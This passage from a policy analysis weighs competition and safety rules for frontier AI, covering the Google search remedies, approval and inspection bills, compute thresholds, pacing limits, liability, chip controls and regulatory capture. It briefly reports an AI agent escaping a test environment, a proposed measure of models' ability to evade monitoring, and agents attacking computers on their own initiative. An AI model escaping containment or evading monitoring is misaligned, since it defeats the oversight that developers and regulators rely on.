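| Structural separation | A 1906 law stopped US railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they partly owned | Cloud companies could not also develop models |
| Equal access and price rules | Utilities published their prices and charged similar customers the same | Cloud companies and developers would serve competitors on equal terms |
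| Interoperability | Telephone companies had to connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers | A common API would make it easier to change models |
| Public option | Minneapolis ran its own waste collection alongside private companies | A government would offer computing to researchers and start-ups |

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separating cloud companies from model businesses to equal-access rules because separation is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a cloud company owns a model business, but checking that it treats every customer equally means auditing its prices and services. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. Narechania and Sitaraman would not separate chips from clouds yet, because combining them may have benefits.

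They also argue that such rules can encourage innovation. Investors may avoid a start-up if a dominant platform could copy its product or favor its own. Rules that kept the owners of internet networks from favoring their own services helped many online companies grow.

Narechania and Sitaraman's argument has held up better for clouds than for models. Anthropic's cloud partners are also its competitors, and separation would remove that conflict. They also warned that open models might quickly fall behind the closed models of large technology companies, but open models have stayed within months of the frontier.

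Early rules based on a wrong forecast of where the market is heading could protect the leader they were meant to restrain. Under a rule like the 1906 railroad law, Amazon could not have both owned part of Anthropic and sold it computing, and Google would have had to choose between its cloud business and Gemini. Without Amazon's money, Anthropic might never have caught up with OpenAI.

Price rules would also go out of date quickly. Suppose a regulator sets a price of $10 per million tokens to match a developer's costs. If the cost of the same capability falls 2.5-fold a year, the price will be 2.5 times the cost after one year and almost 16 times the cost after three. A price ceiling would at least let competitors charge less, but the regulator would still have to decide how much more developers could charge for a better model.

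### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib advise governments to do "nothing, at least for now", even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They accept that competing developers duplicate some spending, but think the resulting innovation is worth far more. They also expect followers to limit how long a leader can charge high prices.

They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model of growth, a company pays for research because a successful invention gives it a temporary monopoly, which lasts until someone else invents something better. A simplified version of the incentive is

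(P − p) × T > F

where P is the company's monthly profit with a new product, p is its monthly profit without it, T is the number of months before rivals match it, and F is the cost of developing it.

Suppose a new model costs $20 billion to develop and stays ahead for four months. A developer with close rivals makes a profit of $1 billion a month without the model and $7 billion with it. The model adds $24 billion in profit over the four months, so it is worth building. If a price rule limited the profit to $3 billion a month, the model would add only $8 billion and the developer would not build it.

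Too much market power can also discourage research. A secure monopolist might already earn $7 billion a month from its old model. If a new model that cost $20 billion to develop raised that to $8 billion, the developer would need 20 months to recover the cost, so it would have little reason to hurry.

Goldstein and Salib describe a "sweet spot" between too little competition and too much. They credit the idea to Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, but in that model more market power always encourages research. The idea comes from a 2005 paper that Aghion and Howitt wrote with three colleagues. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be near the sweet spot, with about four companies at the frontier and others close behind. This is a guess, because nobody has measured where the sweet spot lies for AI.

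Goldstein and Salib's stronger objection is to regulating developers as utilities. The government would have to set quality standards or choose among companies' plans, but even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. They would rather let several companies make large bets, knowing that most will fail.

Goldstein and Salib are also skeptical of a public option, because a government developer would have to compete for scarce chips and for engineers, some of whom Meta has reportedly offered as much as $100 million. They would still support a public project with a goal that private companies are unlikely to pursue. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest sharing developers' profits with users, but Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier developers spend all their profits on research and development.

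The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib deliberately study models separately from chips and clouds, while Narechania and Sitaraman worry most about companies using power in one layer to control another. A government could regulate clouds and leave model prices alone without contradicting itself.

If Goldstein and Salib's forecast is wrong, customers will pay high prices for years while regulators try to undo the damage. Waiting would do the most harm if AI-run research let one developer get far ahead. Its rivals would no longer limit its profits, and the government might have only months to respond.

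### Keeping options open

A government can also take steps now that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. It can review mergers, as well as hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. It can require every large developer to publish the kind of figures that Anthropic now reports as a listed company. It can track how far followers lag behind the leading developers and how often customers switch, and decide in advance what would trigger stricter rules.

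Portability rules would make it easier for customers to switch developers, for example by requiring developers to let them export an agent's stored memory in a common format. Customers would then have reason to switch even when the saving is smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that one developer will become entrenched, which would cost society $100 billion. Strict early rules would prevent this, but would cost $50 billion in lost innovation if the market would have stayed competitive without them. Lighter measures would cost $5 billion in either case and halve the damage from entrenchment. Under these assumptions, the expected cost is $30 billion without intervention, $35 billion with strict rules and $20 billion with lighter measures.

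| Policy | Cost if the market stays competitive | Cost if one developer would become entrenched | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | $50 billion | $0 | $35 billion |
| Waiting | $0 | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Lighter measures | $5 billion | $55 billion | $20 billion |

If the chance of entrenchment were 35% instead of 30%, strict rules would cost less on average than waiting. Nobody can estimate that chance to within five percentage points, so choosing between those two policies is largely guesswork. At 30%, the lighter measures beat waiting if they prevent at least a sixth of the damage.

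Lighter measures, such as portability and monitoring, might not be enough. Portability does little if customers stay because the leader's model is far better, and monitoring does little if regulators cannot act in time on the problems they find. These measures also have drawbacks in a competitive market. A required format, for example, could become outdated and make new kinds of agents harder to build.

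### The Google search case

A US judge dealt with the same uncertainty in a case about Google's search engine. In 2024 the court found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the exclusive default. Those defaults handled half of all US searches and gave Google far more data than its competitors had, which it used to improve its results.

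AI chatbots changed the market before Judge Amit Mehta could decide on a remedy. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, that the court was being "asked to gaze into a crystal ball".

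| Proposed remedy | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered, including for the Gemini app | Google must not use the same tactics in AI |
| Sharing Google's search data | Ordered in part, without advertising data | Google's contracts had kept competitors from collecting enough data |
| Supplying search results and ads to competitors | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms | Competitors need them while they build their own systems |
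| Ban on paying for default placement | Refused for now | It could harm phone makers, browser developers and consumers |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused | Google's dominance did not result clearly enough from its illegal conduct |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused | The government offered no evidence that a sale was feasible |

The order lasts six years and bars Google from paying partners on the condition that they keep its products in place for more than a year. A phone maker could therefore replace Gemini with a better assistant fairly soon.

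The evidence about AI was mixed. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI-written summaries had increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%, and Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine without gaining market share, as far as the court knew.

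AI mattered most to the decision on payments. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022. If the court banned such payments, Apple would probably keep Google as the default because customers preferred it, and Google would save the money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared it might go out of business without the payments. The government's economist predicted that competitors could gain up to 31% of searches, but Mehta found that estimate too speculative.

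Mehta accepted that continued payments might preserve Google's advantage. But AI companies had raised enough money to compete with Google for default placement in a way earlier search companies could not. Mehta offered to reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover. A forced sale of Chrome would have been much harder to reverse.

Google has since strengthened its position in chatbots. By March 2026, Gemini had 22% of visits to leading AI sites, which shows that Google was not as far behind in AI as the 2024 figures suggested. This does not prove the judge wrong, because Gemini also improved, and visits to AI sites are a different measure from OpenAI's estimate.

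Turning the decision into rules took another three months, partly because the two sides disagreed about what counted as an AI product. The government's definition could have covered AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's might have left out any new product that was not a mobile app. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on December 5, the court defined AI products as those for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. Companies that receive Google's data must show every year that they still plan to compete with Google. The court gave OpenAI as an example of a company that should have no trouble showing this.

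Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State governments argue that Google could otherwise use its illegal gains to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In an October filing, Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

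The government filed the case in October 2020, so it has lasted more than six years. At the current pace of one leading release every eight weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 40 leading models in that time. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's doubts about relying on lawsuits. But a court ordering a remedy in 2021 would probably have ignored chatbots.

### Other cases and AI partnerships

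US courts have been reluctant to break up technology companies. A Virginia judge left Google's advertising technology business intact and restricted its conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The two federal antitrust agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). A government that expects to separate cloud businesses from AI model businesses later, through the courts, should take that record into account.

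In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission also reported on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, namely Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change clouds and could give cloud companies confidential information about the developers. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

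In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. In October it gained the power to set special rules for Google's search business. That power covered Google's AI-written search results but at first left out the Gemini assistant, which the US order covers.

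In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp. It opened another that month into whether Google was using publishers' and video makers' work for AI on unfair terms.

The UK decision on Microsoft points to a gap in merger review. A cloud company can gain influence over a developer through shares, computing contracts and sales agreements without controlling it, as Google has with Anthropic. Requiring companies to report such investments would help regulators follow these ties. The US government asked for a reporting requirement in the search case, but Mehta refused because Google's investments were unrelated to its illegal conduct. A general requirement would therefore probably need legislation.

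## Safety rules when the number of developers is unknown

Safety rules can also depend on a forecast of the market. A law that put inspectors inside the three largest US developers would cover most frontier models if those companies made them, but it would miss many if Moonshot, Z.ai and a dozen others published equally capable models for anyone to download. The table compares seven tools in three possible markets.

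| Tool | One dominant developer | Three or four developers | Many open-weight suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Simple, but regulators have no rival model for comparison | Practical, though a delay can change who leads | Useless once the weights are public |
| Evaluators inside companies | Practical | Practical if they keep rivals' secrets | Too few evaluators, and many companies abroad |
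| Liability | Developer can pay for most accidents | Developers can pay for many accidents | Victims may find nobody who can pay |
| Limits on capability growth | Easiest to enforce | Practical if they bind everyone | Developers outside the rules catch up |
| Computing thresholds | Hardly needed | Easy to set | Most needed, but easy to stay below |
| Agreements among developers | Not needed | Possible, but legally risky | Unlikely to last |
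| Controls on chips | Effective | Effective | Slow training, but not the use of downloaded models |

Chip controls are least affected by the number of developers because they rely on there being few chip makers. Regulators can also test models in any of these markets if the testing requirement for a model depends on what it can do rather than who made it. But testing alone does not give regulators a way to recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

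### Approval and inspection

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference | Status |
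|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised by Lori Trahan, without its original Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and limits on capability growth | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

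Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Requiring approval before release suits a small market because reviews need scarce experts. Suppose each review keeps ten specialists busy for two months and each developer releases three models a year. Reviews would require 20 full-time specialists for four developers and 200 for forty.

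When developers are only weeks apart, the timing of approval can also decide who leads. If a regulator took a month longer to approve Claude than GPT, a lot of revenue could move from Anthropic to OpenAI. With one dominant developer that problem disappears, but officials might hesitate to block a model if businesses across much of the economy were waiting for it.

Approval also comes too late to control how a developer uses a model internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the first outside customers did. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and compared it with the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks.

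METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside evaluators may not be able to publish all their evidence. METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from its report, and kept only the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings relied on it. Secrecy will matter more if the same evaluators work with several rival developers. Government evaluators could give a regulator the full evidence and publish less of it, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

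An evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, as AISI and CAISI have shown with Chinese models. But the evaluator won't learn how the developer trained the model or whether the developer has a better, unreleased one.

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set different duties for developers of different sizes. One of its sponsors said it would focus on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This approach spares newcomers some expense, but a developer's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, because a small company can build a capable model cheaply by learning from larger rivals' models.

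### Computing thresholds and the EU AI Act

A computing threshold lets a government write a rule without naming companies. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

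These duties have applied since August 2025. They are separate from the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which a July 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

The same amount of computing produces a better model every year. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, a capability that required 10^25 operations in 2024 will require only 6.4 × 10^23 in 2027, so a threshold still set at 10^25 would not cover it.

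DeepSeek-V3, for example, was probably below the threshold. Researchers often estimate training computation as

C = 6PD

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 roughly matched GPT-4o.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leader on December 3, so trailing developers could match a new capability before a threshold meant to cover it took effect.

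The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. This makes the European rule more flexible than a simple computing limit, but somebody has to notice the model and test it, which becomes harder as the number of suppliers grows.

### Limits on how fast models improve

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI-run research, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause. The limit on research would require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put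 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the assumption that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
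|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland calls the longer wait a good first step but wants a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated today's models from dangerous ones, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

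The effect of a wait also depends on which other developers have to observe it. Closed developers are often less than 60 days apart, so a leader that waited 60 days alone could lose its lead before it used its new model for research. If every closed developer waited, their order might hardly change. But a follower 93 days behind that ignored a 60-to-90-day rule could start using an equally capable model only 3 to 33 days after the leader did. The follower's progress might also slow, because it would have fewer new ideas to copy.

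OpenAI's proposal is less specific. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

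OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss in predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss measures a model after pre-training, so it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning.

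The examples below come from a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on the site oaoage. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o1, which scored 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

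These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan also wants several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee agents, and how a developer allocates its computing power. Outsiders could not check most of these without evaluators inside the company, so a limit based on them would be hard to apply to many suppliers.

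Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three kinds of rules: limits on inputs such as computing, safety requirements, and limits on the speed of progress. Leicht considers input limits easy to measure but easy to game, and would combine all three. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this combination. It would set safety standards and let CAISI require limits on inputs or on growth in capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

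### Liability

A government can impose liability without knowing in advance who will build a dangerous model, but victims must be able to identify someone who is responsible and can pay.

Suppose criminals use an altered copy of an open-weight model to shut down a hospital. The original developer may be abroad, the person who altered the copy may be anonymous, and the company that rented them the computers may not have known about the attack. If the criminals had used a closed model, the hospital would at least know which company ran it, and that company might have records of the requests.

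The proposals also differ on fault. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would hold a developer responsible if it failed to take reasonable care, even if it had complied with AI legislation. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would be simpler for victims if an agent attacked their computers on its own initiative, but it may not cover attacks that a criminal told the agent to carry out. In October, a House Democrat released a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

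Compulsory insurance would help victims of small developers, but it would also raise the cost of entering the market. It would do nothing about a foreign developer with no office or assets in the victim's country.

### Agreements and antitrust law

Three or four developers can negotiate an agreement and watch each other fairly easily. With more developers, someone is more likely to break it. If each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 66% with four developers and 12% with twenty.

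But an agreement among a few large competitors is also the kind that most concerns antitrust authorities. US law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint delay in releasing better models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

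On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. They allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

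The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with each other. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Each chief executive could have decided separately that a slowdown would be wise, especially if it bound everyone else. Companies are also allowed to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition, so campaigning for a mandatory waiting period is legally safer than privately agreeing on one.

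In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance can reassure companies that the government will not sue them for sharing accident reports or test methods. It is also easier to withdraw than an exemption if companies start using safety meetings to discuss prices.

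Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, however, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $2 each a month for a year. Their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. Guidance is therefore probably enough for sharing safety research, which does not restrict what anyone sells, but not for an agreed delay. If lawmakers want a delay, they can avoid most of the problem by requiring it themselves.

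### Controls on chips

A government can restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips without knowing who will use them to train a model. Amodei supports three bills on this, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

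Chip controls can also change how many developers there are. If the November rule on data centers abroad slows Moonshot and other Chinese developers, a few American companies will build a larger share of the most capable models, and approval and inspection will cover more of those models. The controls would then help other safety rules work by making the market more concentrated.

Export controls on chips become less effective as training gets cheaper or China makes better chips. They also do little about models that people have already downloaded, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

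### Whether early rules would protect the leaders

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favor. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Some supporters of regulation share the concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects both leaving AI unregulated and leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

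An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, is better evidence for capture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would apply only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

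The charge is weaker against the November plan, because its waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones and so would restrict the leader most. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could still cover developers that the federal law missed if Congress misjudged the market.

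Even well-meant rules can favor large companies, because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a law costs every developer $500 million a year. In the earlier example, where each frontier developer spends $20 billion a year on development, the market could support 3.4 frontier developers instead of 3.5. But a follower that spends $1 billion a year and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after serving costs would need $5 billion of revenue to break even instead of $3.3 billion. The law could therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors, while doing little to protect them from each other.

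The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, shows how rules can miss newcomers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The six do not include Amazon, which released one of the most capable open-weight models in December, or any Chinese developer.

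There are still good reasons to start making rules while there are few developers. Their leaders now say they want binding rules, and Constantin mentions a July appeal signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. Companies hurt by such a pause have reason to support rules for everyone, but they may lose interest if a rival pulls ahead or investors become impatient. Waiting would also give the industry time to become harder to regulate, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

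Early safety rules are less likely to protect today's leading developers from competition if the rules depend on what a model can do. A regulator could require a safety test for any model that performs above a certain level on private tests, whoever made it, and charge small developers little or nothing for the test. It would also need the power to update that level quickly. The costlier duties, such as hosting evaluators full time, could apply only to companies that run large AI research programs. These rules would not bring foreign open-weight developers under US law, but the regulator could require American companies that host their models to use only tested versions.

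The SAFE AI Act comes close to this approach, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum standard that can adapt as the technology changes. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about ten leading models in that time. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power to halt a dangerous model, which the bill would grant almost immediately.
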